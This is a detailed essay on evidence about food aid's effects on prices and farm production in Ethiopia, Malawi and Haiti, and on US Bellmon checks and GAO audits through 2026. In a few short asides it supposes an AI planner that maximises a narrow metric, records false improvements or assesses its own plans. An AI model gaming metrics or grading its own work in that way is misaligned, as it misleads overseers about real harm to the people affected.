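At the higher price, consumers would have been $159 million worse off and farmers $125 million better off. The lower price therefore gave the country a net gain of $34 million, on top of the value of the free wheat. Some 4.3 million households that bought wheat gained an average of about $37 a year, while 800,000 households that sold it lost about $157 each, when Ethiopia's poverty line was about $132 a year. An AI planner that maximised either the total gain or the number of households that gained would count this as a success and have no reason to compensate the sellers.

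The simulated fall is probably too large. First, the simulation treats all the aid as replacing wheat that people would otherwise have bought. If recipients ate 30% of it as extra food, the same method gives a fall of about 28%. Second, the simulation assumes that no trader would have imported wheat in place of the aid. Levinsohn and McMillan justify this by noting that transport costs had kept commercial imports close to zero. But the simulated price without aid is about 50% above the actual one, and some imports might have become profitable at that price.

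McMillan and Barrett Kirwan later challenged the result in *Food Aid and Poverty* (2007), arguing that the prices farmers actually received had not followed the simulated fall. The later research by Arega and Shively also makes a fall of a third hard to believe. In the zones they studied, aid came to about 14 kilograms per person a year, mostly wheat, or nearly half as much as the local wheat harvest, yet they found no clear link between deliveries and lower wheat prices.

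However, these methods measure somewhat different things. Levinsohn and McMillan compared a country that receives aid every year with one that receives none. Arega and Shively, like Hoddinott and colleagues, asked whether prices changed when deliveries changed. If aid arrives steadily, it could keep prices constantly lower without causing a noticeable dip after each delivery. Traders could also spread the effect across the country, lowering prices even in districts that receive little aid. Comparisons between places or months would miss much of both effects. The Ethiopian studies are therefore good evidence that individual deliveries rarely disrupt local markets, but weaker evidence about how decades of aid affected the national price of wheat.

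The Mexican experiment included villages that got nothing, so it could detect a steady effect within the villages. Cunha and colleagues estimate that in the less developed villages, lower prices made choosing food over cash worth an extra 28 pesos a month, about 14% of the value of the box, to a household that bought all its food. The estimate is so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance. Farming households did not clearly lose. Farm profits in villages that got food were somewhat higher than in villages that got nothing and slightly lower than in villages that got cash, but the survey measured profits badly.

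| Study | Design | Setting | Effect on prices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunha and colleagues | Randomised experiment | 194 Mexican villages, 2003–05 | Foods in the box 3.7% cheaper than with no aid and 3.9% cheaper than with cash | Mostly packaged foods that local farmers did not grow |
| Hoddinott and colleagues | Comparison within districts | 233 Ethiopian localities, 2015 | No clear effect overall; a 1.2% fall in remote markets | Prices from memory; could miss a steady or national effect |
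| Arega and Shively | Monthly prices and deliveries, allowing for weather and harvests | 37 Ethiopian zones, 2007–10 | No link, or a weak one | Zone averages may conceal local falls |
| Tadesse and Shively | Monthly prices and estimated deliveries | Three Ethiopian markets, 1996–2006 | A fall only above a certain shipment size | Few markets; rough delivery data |
| Tschirley and colleagues | Study of maize markets | Mozambique, early 1990s | Large enough to discourage farmers and traders | War and drought also disrupted prices |
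| Dorosh and colleagues | Model using household purchases | Maputo, Mozambique | Negligible harm to farming | Depends on how readily buyers switch between types of maize |
| Levinsohn and McMillan | Simulation using assumed responses to price | Ethiopia, 1999 | Wheat about 35% cheaper | No measured price change; no commercial imports |

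## Whether farmers grew less food

A lower price reduces farmers' income, but it doesn't necessarily mean they grew less. Economists have tried to measure food aid's effect on harvests since the 1960s, and their estimates range from large losses to a gain. Much of that range comes from differences in method.

### National harvests

The early debate was largely about India, a major buyer of American surplus wheat. Economists fitted equations linking shipments, prices and harvests to past figures, then estimated what farmers would have grown without the aid. J. S. Mann published one such study in 1967. *Does Food Aid Disrupt Local Food Market?* (Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann, 2014) lists it among the studies of national data that found aid strongly discouraged farmers from growing food. By 1977, when Paul Isenman and Hans Singer reviewed the debate, many economists were worried enough to want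 little or no food aid outside emergencies.

These estimates rested on very little data. Gary Seevers modeled India with six equations, using figures from 1952 to 1963, and a couple of bad monsoons in those twelve years could change the results considerably. He also counted it as a benefit when Indian farmers moved land from cereals to export crops, which an economist interested only in grain would count as a loss.

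India, South Korea and Taiwan all took large amounts of food aid while their own food production grew rapidly. That doesn't show whether the aid held production back, because it might have grown faster without the aid.

In sub-Saharan Africa the trend looked much worse. Abdulai, Barrett and Hoddinott (2005) report in *Does food aid really have disincentive effects?* that food production per person there fell steeply between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while food aid rose nearly fivefold. Failed harvests also bring aid, so aid would rise as production fell even if it had no effect on farming. Some observers still concluded that the aid had caused the fall.

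Lavy (1990), in *Does food aid depress food production?*, tried to separate cause from effect with vector autoregression, which relates each year's figures to those of earlier years. He found that countries that received more aid went on to grow more food than their past harvests would suggest, especially where farmers used a lot of fertiliser. He argued that governments with a reliable supply of food aid could spend less on imports and more on farming, particularly when donors insisted on it. Abdulai and colleagues also found that aid may have raised African food production per person in the short term.

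These results make it unlikely that food aid caused a large drop in food production across Africa. They are weaker evidence that aid raised production, because aid often arrives after a drought, when the next harvest would usually be better anyway. Allowing for past harvests corrects for this only if the equations accurately describe a normal recovery. A regional average could also hide losses in the countries most exposed to aid, such as Botswana, Cape Verde, Mauritania and Mauritius, where aid made up more than half of the food available.

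### Selection bias

Household surveys provide many more observations than national statistics, but simple comparisons between households can mislead. Abdulai and colleagues used surveys of rural Ethiopia from 1994 and 1995. A simple comparison made food aid look very harmful, because households that received it worked less, invested less in their farms and were less likely to join groups that share farm labour.

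However, officials choose who gets food, and they sometimes choose people too ill or disabled to work, who would have worked less than their neighbours anyway. Comparing recipients with their neighbours can then produce selection bias, the error that arises when people who receive aid already differed from those who do not.

Suppose a village has 100 households. In 20 of them the adults are frail and do 10 hours of farm work a week, and in the other 80 they are fit and do 40 hours. Officials give food to 18 of the frail households and 12 of the fit ones, and nobody changes how much they work. The recipients average 22 hours a week and everyone else averages about 39. An economist who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that food aid had cut farm work by almost half. The difference disappears when frail recipients are compared with frail non-recipients, and fit recipients with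 fit non-recipients.

Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann's figures, which combine several rounds of the same Ethiopian survey, show differences of this kind. Households in food for work harvested an average of 516 kilograms of crops, 58% less than the 1,237 kilograms harvested by households without aid. But they also farmed less land, an average of 1.0 hectare compared with 1.7. Their harvest per hectare was about 29% smaller, so the difference in land alone accounts for half of the gap. They also had little more than half as much livestock, which meant less manure for their fields.

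Abdulai and colleagues allowed for several such differences at once by comparing households in the same places that were similar in size and land, and whose heads were of the same sex and similar in age and education. The apparent disincentives then vanished. Hoddinott (2004) wrote, slightly more cautiously, in *Examining the incentive effects of food aid on household behaviour* that they "largely vanish".

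This kind of adjustment works only for characteristics that surveyors recorded. Selection bias can also hide harm. Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann describe how local leaders in Ethiopia choose who gets food, and think the recipients probably include politically connected families. If those families were already better farmers, they could still look productive after aid had led them to farm less.

Comparing neighbours also misses market-wide effects. If free maize lowers the price in a village, farmers with and without rations may all plant less, and the two groups would look the same. Abdulai and colleagues acknowledge that poorly targeted aid could hurt farmers who receive none. They doubt this effect is generally large, because they found no fall in production across Africa as a whole.

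### A simulated economy

Gelan (2007), in *Does food aid have disincentive effects on local production?*, simulated the entire Ethiopian economy to try to capture effects on people outside the programme. His computable general equilibrium model is a set of equations in which the markets for food, labour, land and other goods must all balance at once. Starting from figures for 2000, he removed the food that donors gave away but kept food for work. He then ran the model again with donors paying households the same value in cash.

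| Change from 2000 | Free food removed | Free food replaced with cash |
|---|---|---|
| Price of food crops | +2.5% | +2.6% |
| Output of food crops | +2.2% | +4.5% |
| Welfare of farm households | −0.1% | +1.9% |
| Welfare of all households | −1.0% | +1.6% |

The free food was worth about 4% of the value of the country's food crops. In the model, removing it raised crop output by about 2%, so each birr's worth of free food had displaced roughly half a birr's worth of local crops. In his summary, Gelan presents removing food aid as good for households overall, but in his results households benefit overall only when they receive cash instead.

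Gelan built much of this disincentive into the model by treating food aid as a perfect substitute for local food. Modellers more often assume that people see imported and local food as somewhat different. By Gelan's figures, wheat made up about 80% of food aid but only 6% of the food Ethiopians consumed. A family that prefers teff might well keep buying some after receiving free wheat, which would reduce the loss to local farmers. His main simulation also assumes that farmers can easily take on unused land and unemployed workers, which helps output rise once the aid stops. The model can estimate how large the harm could be under these assumptions, but it cannot show that the harm occurred.

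Gelan also disputed how economists had read the household surveys. He quotes a 2003 summary by Hoddinott that reported two exceptions to the finding of no harm. Households that had received aid a year earlier were very slightly less likely to grow enset, a staple plant related to the banana. Recipients also spent less time on their crops, but made up for it with extra work off the farm. Hoddinott took this to mean that aid had not made people work less. Gelan replied that critics of food aid fear exactly this shift of work away from farms. Both points are reasonable, because a family can work as hard as before and still grow less food.

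### Farmers who stop growing a crop

The enset result also points to a gap in many studies of food production. Researchers who measure only how much farmers grow can miss farmers who have given up a crop.

Suppose 100 farmers each grow 400 kilograms of wheat, and ten of them stop after several years of food aid. The other 90 carry on as before. Total output has fallen by 10%, but an economist who looks only at current wheat growers will see no change in output per grower. If the ten who stopped had instead grown less than the others, average output per grower would have risen.

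The economists Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann looked for this effect in rural Ethiopia. They used five rounds of interviews, held between 1994 and 2009, from a survey that followed about 1,500 households in 18 villages. They concentrated on wheat because it made up about three-quarters of the food aid in these villages. In each round, between 24% and 32% of households grew wheat.

They estimated separately whether a household grew wheat and how much it grew if it did. This required a variable that would affect whether a household grew wheat but not how much. They chose the share of the planting season taken up by religious holidays, because earlier research had found that religion influenced which crops Ethiopian farmers chose but not how productive they were. The choice was shaky because more holidays made households less likely to grow wheat in some years and more likely in others.

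Food aid slightly reduced the chance that a household grew wheat. An extra 10 kilograms of wheat aid in every round lowered it by about 3%. Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann also give 3% as the effect of the average amount of aid, which is roughly consistent, since wheat aid averaged about 7 kilograms per household in each round, including the many households that got none. Among households that still grew wheat, aid had no clear effect on how much they produced.

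The paper does not make clear whether the 3% fall is proportional or in percentage points. About 28% of households grew wheat in an average round. A proportional fall would reduce that share to a little over 27%, but a fall of three percentage points would reduce it to 25%, meaning that about one wheat grower in ten had stopped.

Selection bias may also explain part of the result. Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann included each household's average aid over all five rounds to account for lasting differences between households, and the 3% comes from this average. But a household that keeps receiving aid may have land that is bad for wheat. The estimates for aid in the current year are less prone to this bias, and they show a clear effect only in 1994, when an extra 10 kilograms lowered the chance of growing wheat by about 6%.

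The finding on quantity is also imprecise. Each kilogram of wheat aid reduced a grower's harvest by an estimated 0.6 kilograms. The margin of error runs from a loss of 1.7 kilograms to a gain of 0.5, so a substantial loss remains possible.

Some of the families that gave up wheat may have planted something else. The share of households growing wheat in these villages also rose from 24% in 1994 to 32% in 2009, so if aid discouraged some people from growing it, other changes more than made up for that.

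Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann suggest that farmers giving up a crop could explain why economists found losses in national data but not in household surveys. This may explain some of the disagreement, but a 3% effect is too small to account for large national losses. The findings also don't divide strictly by type of data, since Lavy found a gain using national data.

Beginning in 2004, when Ethiopia started its safety net and the number of recipients rose, aid also changed who traded wheat. An extra 10 kilograms of aid raised the chance that wheat growers sold some of their crop by about 7% in 2004 and 24% in 2009. In 2004 it also made households slightly less likely to buy wheat. Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann suspect that the expanded programme was sending food to some families that already had enough. More sellers and fewer buyers would tend to lower prices, although the studies of Ethiopian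 markets found little sign of this.

This suggests that an AI planner should track people who leave an activity as well as those who stay. If it monitored only the average harvest of current wheat growers, it could drive some farmers out of wheat and still record an improvement.

### Haiti

Most of the damage to Haiti's farmers that people often blame on food aid came from trade. Marcia Biggs, reporting for PBS in April 2025, traced it to 1986, when the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend to Haiti if the country cut its tariffs. The American government was subsidising its rice farmers at the time, which helped them export cheaply. A further deal under President Bill Clinton cut Haiti's import tariffs from 35% to 3%.

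American rice then sold in Haiti for a fraction of the price of local rice. Albert Pierre Joseph, whose father had put 15 children through school by farming, told Biggs that the lower tariff had reduced the family's income. Many other farmers abandoned their land.

Clinton apologised for the policy in March 2010, at a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said rich countries had believed they should sell food to poor countries so that those countries could skip farming and move straight to industry. He added that this may have been good for some farmers in Arkansas, his home state, but had cost Haiti the capacity to grow its own rice. The apology was about commercial exports rather than food aid.

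Food aid and cheap imports are easy to confuse here because Clinton spoke two months after an earthquake, when the United States was also sending Haiti a lot of free food. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, USAID sent 90,000 tonnes of American crops and raised its annual spending on food aid to Haiti from about $35 million to $140 million. Haiti was importing 26,000 tonnes of rice a month, about 80% of the rice it consumed. The emergency aid therefore weighed about as much as three and a half months of rice imports, and it was a temporary increase on top of decades of cheap imports.

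The aid may still have done some harm. Chavannes Jean-Baptiste, who leads a Haitian farmers' organisation, said that donors had sent too much food when they could have bought some locally. USAID warned in April 2010 that continued large volumes of food aid would discourage local production, though it expected the immediate effects to be temporary. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how much less food farmers grew. Haiti's experience makes it more believable that cheap food from abroad can lead farmers to stop growing a crop, but it doesn't show how much food aid contributed.

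### Malawi in 2002 and 2003

Malawi is a better test because officials recorded the forecast, the imports and the harvests that followed. After a poor harvest in 2001, the country ran short of food, and by March 2002 many people were eating unripe maize from the fields. A mission from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Food Programme visited in April and May and estimated that Malawi would need to import about 485,000 tonnes of cereals over the following year, including about 208,000 tonnes of food aid.

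Oxfam's *Food aid or hidden dumping?* (2005) presents what happened next as a clear case of donors hurting farmers by overreacting to the forecast and flooding the country with maize. Later FAO/WFP missions give a different account.

| | Oxfam | FAO/WFP |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast shortage | 600,000 tonnes | 485,000 tonnes |
| Food aid | Close to 600,000 tonnes sent | About 208,000 tonnes planned |
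| Other imports | 350,000–500,000 tonnes | 235,000 tonnes of maize by the government and at least 100,000 informally |
| Maize price | Fell from $250 to $100 a tonne within a year | Record high in February 2002; low by April 2003 |
| Harvests | Maize, cassava and rice "fell markedly" | Maize up 22% in 2003, then down 14% in 2004; cassava up 15% in 2003 |

The biggest disagreement is over the amount of aid. *The Malawi Experience 2001-3*, published by the southern African research network SARPN, supports the lower figure. It describes a 2002 agreement to cover a shortage of 500,000 to 600,000 tonnes with about 250,000 tonnes of bulk imports, 200,000 tonnes of relief and 100,000 tonnes of informal trade. Oxfam's figure for aid is as large as the whole shortage, so Oxfam or its source, a 2004 consultant's report, may have given the shortage as the amount of aid. Deliveries could have differed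 from the plan, but relief would have had to be almost three times the planned amount to match Oxfam's figure.

Oxfam was right that Malawi ended up with too much maize. The government had paid about $290 a tonne for its imports and offered them to the public at a subsidised 17 kwacha a kilogram. Meanwhile, traders were bringing in maize from Mozambique and Tanzania and selling it nearby for 10 to 12 kwacha. By the end of March 2003 the government had sold only 39,000 tonnes, and its reserve agency held 251,000 tonnes, including some older purchases. That month the British minister Clare Short warned Parliament that large reserves could seriously jeopardise the maize market after the coming harvest (Hansard, 2003).

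Tschirley (2005), in *Anticipating and responding to drought emergencies in southern Africa*, also concluded that Malawi had created a major oversupply. But food aid was probably less than half of the extra supply. If aid arrived as planned, it made up 208,000 of at least 543,000 tonnes. The rest came from government imports and informal trade, and informal trade may have been well above 100,000 tonnes. Donors, officials and traders were all responding to the same shortage.

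The fall in price was also partly good, because maize had been extremely expensive during the famine and one purpose of sending food was to bring the price down. Farmers were harmed by any further fall below the price in a normal year, and that fall was smaller than the full drop from $250 to $100.

Oxfam's claim about production does not fit the first harvest after the aid. In 2003, Malawian farmers planted maize on 4% more land and harvested 22% more maize. Better rain helped, and so did a programme that gave free seed and fertiliser to many poor farmers. FAO/WFP also attributed part of the increase to food aid, because farmers who did not have to search for food had more time to plant and weed, and fewer families ate their maize before it ripened. The World Food Programme distributes food aid, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the explanation is plausible. Some families that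 had grown nothing the year before were farming again.

Oxfam may have had the next harvest in mind. In April 2003, the mission had warned that low prices were discouraging maize production and that farmers might plant less the following season. Maize output fell by 14% in 2004, according to FAO/WFP (2004). The mission mainly blamed rains that started late and ended early in the south, but it also listed low maize prices and expensive fertiliser and credit as causes. Production of cassava and sweet potatoes rose by about 13%, which contradicts Oxfam's claim that cassava fell and suggests some farmers may have been switching crops.

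Oversupply therefore probably discouraged some maize farming in Malawi, but the effect came a year after the first harvest, so checking only that harvest would have missed it. Food aid was one cause of the oversupply, but the FAO/WFP figures do not separate its effect on the 2004 harvest from those of the rain, the government's unsold maize and the traders' imports.

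## Market checks before shipment and monitoring afterwards

American law already required a check against oversupply like Malawi's, at least for American food. Under the Bellmon amendment of 1977, before the government supplies food aid, it must determine that the receiving country has adequate storage and that distributing the food will not cause a "substantial disincentive to, or interference with" local production or marketing. Officials call this a Bellmon determination.

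The amendment gave foreign farmers the protection that the 1954 law had lacked. But it set no numerical threshold for "substantial", so its effect depended on who did the analysis, what data they had, and whether anyone would delay a shipment because of the results.

### How officials made the determination

USAID's *Background Paper and Guide to Addressing Bellmon Amendment Concerns* (1985) describes the procedure. American officials in the receiving country wrote the analysis. They collected five years of figures on harvests, imports, stocks, consumption and prices, both for the donated food and for local foods that people might buy instead. They then looked for signs of harm, such as low local prices in years of high imports. In Washington, USDA reviewed the analysis and other departments could comment. USDA's general sales manager, whose office handled export credit, made the final decision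 and reported it to Congress.

The depth of the analysis depended on how much of the country's staple food had come from American aid over the past five years. If the share was above 2%, officials were to watch for possible harm, and if it approached 10%, they might need to examine the market thoroughly. The guide cites a survey of 99 developing countries in 1977–78, in which cereal aid from all donors made up more than 10% of staple food in only seven countries and no more than 2% in 58.

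The guide noted that small shipments could also do harm, for example if they arrived during an unexpected surplus or if farmers sold little of what they grew. It encouraged but did not require more detailed analysis in such cases.

After a negative finding, the United States would not sign a new agreement until the receiving government had accepted changes that removed or offset the harm, although shipments it had already authorised would go ahead. Officials could avoid a negative finding by adding measures to help farmers, such as higher official crop prices or more spending on agriculture. The guide allowed for emergencies in which there was no time to study the question in depth.

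The guide also told officials to expect serious problems in only a few countries, so for most countries the analysis needed only enough data "to show that substantial disincentives aren't likely to occur". This expectation had some basis, because the guide's review of the research had found little evidence of widespread harm. But an official who followed the instruction would collect reasons to approve a shipment rather than test whether it was safe.

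### Calculating a maximum tonnage

Two other checks produced an actual limit in tonnes. USDA calculated the first, known as the usual marketing requirement, to keep food aid from displacing normal commercial imports. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined these calculations in a study of monetization. GAO's *International Food Assistance* (2011) gives the formula:

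maximum tonnage = consumption + exports + stocks − (domestic production + imports)

Suppose a country needs 300,000 tonnes of wheat for consumption and 10,000 for its stocks, and exports none. It expects to harvest 120,000 tonnes and import 150,000. The United States could then supply up to 40,000 tonnes.

The limit depends heavily on the consumption figure. If an analyst raises that figure by 10%, to 330,000 tonnes, the limit rises by 75%, to 70,000. The analyst can't settle on the right figure from past records, because economists usually calculate consumption from production, trade and changes in stocks. A figure calculated that way for the same year would leave almost no gap for aid to fill. The limit therefore depends mostly on someone's judgement of how much food the country needs beyond what it is getting. That judgement is fairly easy after a failed harvest, when normal consumption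 is a reasonable guide, but much harder in an ordinary year.

The formula also leaves out prices and people's ability to pay. A country may need another 40,000 tonnes of wheat because many of its people cannot afford enough to eat. Giving them the wheat would help meet that need, but selling it at the old price would not.

The second limit came from the Bellmon Estimation for Title II, or BEST, a series of country studies. Title II is the part of the food aid law that covers donations. USAID hired a private contractor, Fintrac, to carry out the studies from August 2008. Fintrac's analysts looked for a food that each country imported in large amounts and could not grow enough of. They checked import rules, the number of likely buyers and other food aid on its way, and visited each country to interview importers and millers.

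They also estimated what a commercial importer would pay for the same food, including shipping, duties and inland transport. They expected a fair sale price to be within about 10% of that estimate. They generally limited sales to 10% of the country's commercial imports of the food. In the example above, that would be 15,000 tonnes, well under half of USDA's limit.

The two limits protect different people. BEST favoured foods that a country already imported, so traders would bear more of the loss than farmers. USDA's calculation protects those imports, so local farmers bear more of the loss.

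### What auditors found in 2011

In fiscal year 2010 the two agencies spent more than $300 million to buy and ship 540,000 tonnes of food for sale, a practice known as monetization. Most buyers wanted the food in bulk. According to *U.S. Food Aid (Part 10)*, a review of monetization, the practice had already cut processed and packaged food to less than half of non-emergency shipments by the mid-1990s, although Congress had set a minimum of 75%.

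The limits on tonnage were not much better. GAO checked the first 12 spreadsheets it received from USDA and found mistakes in eight. Some column totals were smaller than the sum of their parts, some five-year averages used only three years of data, and some totals counted themselves in the sum. USDA corrected these errors when GAO pointed them out.

The consumption figures were a more serious problem because the spreadsheets gave no source or formula for them. One was more than double the figure GAO calculated by the standard method, and another was 80% above GAO's. In the earlier example, doubling the consumption figure would raise the limit from 40,000 tonnes to 340,000.

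GAO could compare USDA's limit with BEST's for 12 combinations of country, food and year, and USDA's was higher every time. The agencies sometimes approved more than either limit allowed.

| Food and country | BEST limit (tonnes) | USDA limit (tonnes) | Approved for sale (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, Malawi, 2009 | 8,000 | 29,200 | 51,140 |
| Wheat, Uganda, 2009 | 31,000 | 53,000 | 36,550 |
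| Wheat, Burundi, 2010 | 0 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Rice, Liberia, 2010 | 3,427 | 34,500 | 10,100 |

USAID exceeded the BEST limit in 6 of the 11 cases where a study was available, and USDA did so in 2 of 3. The agencies exceeded USDA's looser limits less often, in 10 of 59 cases for USAID and 5 of 34 for USDA. The Malawian case also shows the danger of approving sales separately, because USDA approved 30,000 tonnes, just over its own limit, and USAID approved another 21,140.

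USAID officials told GAO that the limits were only one factor in their decisions, which also drew on informal discussions with staff abroad and with the aid organisations. There may have been good reasons to exceed some of the limits. But USAID acknowledged that it did not systematically record its reasons, and USDA gave GAO no written justification for these cases, so nobody could later check whether the exceptions had been wise.

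GAO also compared approved sales with commercial imports in 87 cases. Sales came to more than 10% of imports in about half of the cases, more than 25% in 24, and more than 100% in 10. These figures show a risk to trade but don't prove damage. The percentage can be very high because a country buys little of a food commercially, which may explain the most extreme case, at 1,190%. It is also a poor measure of the effect on farmers, who may not grow the food at all.

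Timing weakened the checks further. One organisation applied in August 2008 to sell American food in Bangladesh and expected to get $1,300 a tonne. It made the sale 17 months later, for $800 a tonne. By then, a market study from the time of the application would have been out of date. BEST studies had the same weakness. The projects they informed typically ran for three to five years, but the studies contained no price forecasts and Fintrac had not updated them.

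Nobody knew how much harm the sales had done, because neither agency evaluated markets afterwards. Aid organisations already reported the prices they received, but the agencies did not use these reports to look for effects on local farming or trade. GAO recommended evaluations after each sale, and both agencies broadly agreed.

Selling food to pay for a project was expensive even when the sale harmed no one. Over three years the agencies spent $722 million on food and shipping and raised $503 million from the sales. USAID recovered 76% of its costs and USDA 58%. One cargo of wheat for Malawi in 2008 cost $3.9 million to buy and $4.5 million to ship.

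### When the seller writes the assessment

BEST studies covered only 11 of USAID's 63 cases between 2008 and 2010. For the rest, USAID relied on analyses by the organisations that would receive the food. USDA relied on such analyses for all its Bellmon determinations, gave the organisations no guidance on method, and did not verify their conclusions with its own assessments. GAO warned that these organisations were not independent because they received both the food and the money from selling it.

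Two-thirds of the 29 organisations that GAO surveyed said they would scale back their projects and help fewer people if a food aid sale brought in less than they expected. An analyst who concluded that a market could not absorb the food could put a colleague's clinic or farm-training scheme at risk. That could easily lead an honest person to give the sale the benefit of the doubt. GAO did not test whether this pressure had distorted any assessments.

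A seller has some reason to avoid flooding a market, because doing so lowers the price of its own cargo, but it has no financial reason to count other sellers' losses. Suppose an organisation sells 1,000 tonnes in the isolated market described earlier, where local farmers grow about 10,000 tonnes and grain costs $200 a tonne. The price falls by 12.5%, so the organisation receives $175,000 rather than $200,000. Farmers' receipts fall by about $316,000, mostly to the benefit of buyers. An assessment that considered only whether the organisation had received a fair price would leave out the farmers' loss.

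Hiring an independent analyst removes this conflict from the analysis but not from the decision. Fintrac had no project to fund, but USAID still exceeded Fintrac's limits more than half the time. USAID had its own reasons to approve sales, since they paid for its development work. USDA is supposed to help American farmers sell their crops.

An AI planner that assessed its own plans would have a similar conflict of interest if its score depended on carrying them out. So would a company that wrote the only risk report on its own model. A separate assessor would help, but only if the people in charge had to follow the limits it set or explain in writing why they had not.

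### Late paperwork and missing evaluations

Six years later, GAO's *International Food Assistance* (2017) examined 38 projects that the agencies had started in fiscal years 2014 and 2015 to check whether the agencies had documented each Bellmon determination before signing the agreement, as their own rules required. GAO also read 35 final evaluations and reports to see whether anyone had looked at effects on local markets.

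| Programme | Determination documented before signing | Final reports that considered market effects |
|---|---|---|
| USAID emergency aid | 6 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| USAID development projects | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| USDA school feeding (McGovern-Dole) | 2 of 18 | 1 of 12, in part |
| USDA Food for Progress | 5 of 6 | 0 of 8 |

The three USAID failures were all projects in Bangladesh that included monetization. Officials there mistakenly thought a new approval process covered the Bellmon requirement. In USDA's school-feeding programme, nine of the 18 projects had neither the supporting analysis nor the official's decision on file at signing. USDA completed some of this paperwork 28 months late, and in at least two cases it noticed the omission only because of the audit.

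Late paperwork does not show that the food did harm. School meals go to children in fairly small amounts, so they carry less risk than selling a shipload of wheat. But a determination signed two years into a project cannot have influenced the decision to start it.

The perfect record for emergency aid means only that GAO found a statement of compliance with the amendment in all six project agreements. The World Food Programme ran all six projects and did its own market analysis, and GAO did not assess whether the statements were right.

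The one evaluation that discussed markets said that a school-feeding project might have made local rice production somewhat less competitive, but concluded that the amounts were too small to be disruptive. The other 34 did not address the question, and neither agency had required them to. USAID did require price monitoring from organisations that gave out cash or vouchers. The World Food Programme reassessed the value of its cash and vouchers if staple prices moved by 10% or more.

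### Why low prices did not prove harm

GAO also looked for harm itself, using the World Food Programme's monthly price records from nine countries that had received American food between 2014 and 2016. For each food in each market, it predicted the price from the time of year and the long-term trend. It called a price unusually low if the price was more than one standard deviation (a measure of the typical gap between actual and predicted prices) below the prediction. Between August 2015 and July 2016, 209 of 1,765 prices (12%) were unusually low.

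That 12% may be no more than normal. If prices varied around their predictions in a bell-shaped pattern, about 16% would be that low by chance, even without any food aid. Real prices do not follow this pattern exactly, and a single year can be unusual, so 16% is only a rough guide. Still, 12% gives no reason to think that low prices were especially common. Unusually high prices were about twice as common as unusually low ones, at 23%, which is to be expected in countries that donors were helping through a crisis.

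GAO said that it could not attribute the low prices to food aid. Its model did not account for harvests, weather or the amount of aid, and GAO did not compare these markets with similar markets that had received no aid. It also counted every month for which it had prices in each country, including months and districts without deliveries.

The label "unusually low" can be misleading, as it was for maize prices in the district of Nsanje in Malawi. American food arrived there from October 2015 to April 2016, and GAO reported unusually low prices in March and April. Its analysis for Nsanje used monthly changes in price rather than the price itself, and GAO explained in a footnote that maize was much more expensive than normal because of a severe drought. GAO had therefore found an unusually sharp fall from a very high price. Local market experts and aid staff thought the deliveries might have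 caused the fall, and they said the fall had helped people afford food.

Guatemala's maize prices were more worrying. In August 2015, white maize in the main wholesale market was about 17% cheaper than predicted, while USDA's school-feeding projects were handing out food in several regions. GAO confirmed that prices in general had not fallen, but without a comparison market, it could not tell whether the aid, a good harvest or cheaper imports had caused the low maize price.

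The same method can miss real harm, because the long-term trend includes any steady effect of yearly aid. It also requires long price records with few gaps. GAO dropped a third of its price series because they covered less than five years, and then more than a quarter of the rest because of gaps, which left fewer than half.

A price alarm can still be useful if people treat it as a reason to investigate. An AI planner could watch far more markets than an aid agency can, and pause deliveries whenever prices fell sharply. To learn whether its deliveries caused the drop, it would need prices from comparable places where it had not intervened.

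### The checks in 2026

GAO's tracking page for the second audit, *International Food Assistance* (2017), lists all eight recommendations as implemented. USAID began requiring market monitoring for longer emergency projects in December 2016 and extended the requirement to development projects in its 2018 guidance. USDA now requires organisations that run its school-feeding projects to provide a market study every year. It also requires an assessment after each Food for Progress sale, and it told GAO that independent evaluators have done these assessments since 2018.

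These changes fixed the largest gap GAO had found, at least on paper. GAO closed most of the recommendations because the agencies had rewritten their guidance. New guidance does not show that the new studies are good enough to detect harm, or that anyone has changed a project because of one.

The closure of USAID also put some of this progress in doubt. USAID's monitoring rules for Food for Peace were in its own guidance, and USDA has not kept all of USAID's requirements. For example, USDA told applicants in its *FY 2025 Food for Peace Notice of Funding Opportunity Questions and Answers* (2026) that they would not have to carry out the environmental reviews USAID had required.

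USDA's *Food for Peace Notice of Funding Opportunity Fiscal Year 2025* offers $357 million for emergency projects in seven countries and excludes cash, vouchers and food grown outside the United States. Applicants must assert that, "to the best of their knowledge", the food will not cause a substantial disincentive to local production or marketing, and explain why it will not displace American commercial sales. They must cite data for these claims "as practicable".

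The organisation that wants the food is therefore again the one vouching for its safety. USDA does score the answer, but market effects share 20 of the 100 main points with transport, storage and ration sizes. None of the nine standard indicators of a project's results is a market price, though applicants may propose their own indicators. USDA says it will regularly monitor and evaluate projects on the ground. It does not require organisations to commission outside evaluations, and it lets them decide whether to use outside monitors.

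USDA has far fewer people to check these claims than USAID had. Gawel (2026) reported in *Means to an end* that Food for Peace had 300 staff at USAID and 26 at USDA. Many of the 300 would have had jobs unrelated to market analysis, so the loss of market expertise may be smaller or larger than the totals suggest. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins told Congress that the team was confident it could manage the transition.

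Outside information has also become less dependable. USAID ended the BEST studies in fiscal year 2015 and came to rely on market reports from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which it had created in 1985 to warn of food crises. In 2017 GAO described the network as a leading source of such warnings, covering about 36 countries. FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and began publishing again later that year.

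Monetization could soon expand again. USDA has offered another round of grants for it in the Foreign Agricultural Service's *Food for Progress Program Notice of Funding Opportunity Fiscal Year 2026*. When an applicant asked whether Food for Peace would also allow monetization, USDA said that the main aim was to distribute food directly, but encouraged applicants to explore everything the law permits.

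In July 2026, USDA's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) asked for advice on longer-term projects, including which American crops would be suitable for monetization and how to make better use of such sales without creating a substantial disincentive or "any negative market impact". It also called for projects to avoid "all adverse impacts to U.S. export markets". These aims can conflict, because food aid that replaces imports spares local farmers but takes sales from exporters, some of them American.

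## Buying locally, giving cash, and the side effects of both

Donors can check a local market before each shipment of food from overseas, or they can replace the shipments. They can buy food in or near the country where people need it, which is called local and regional procurement. They can also give households cash, or vouchers to exchange for food at approved shops. Both alternatives still change prices and can hurt people outside the programme.

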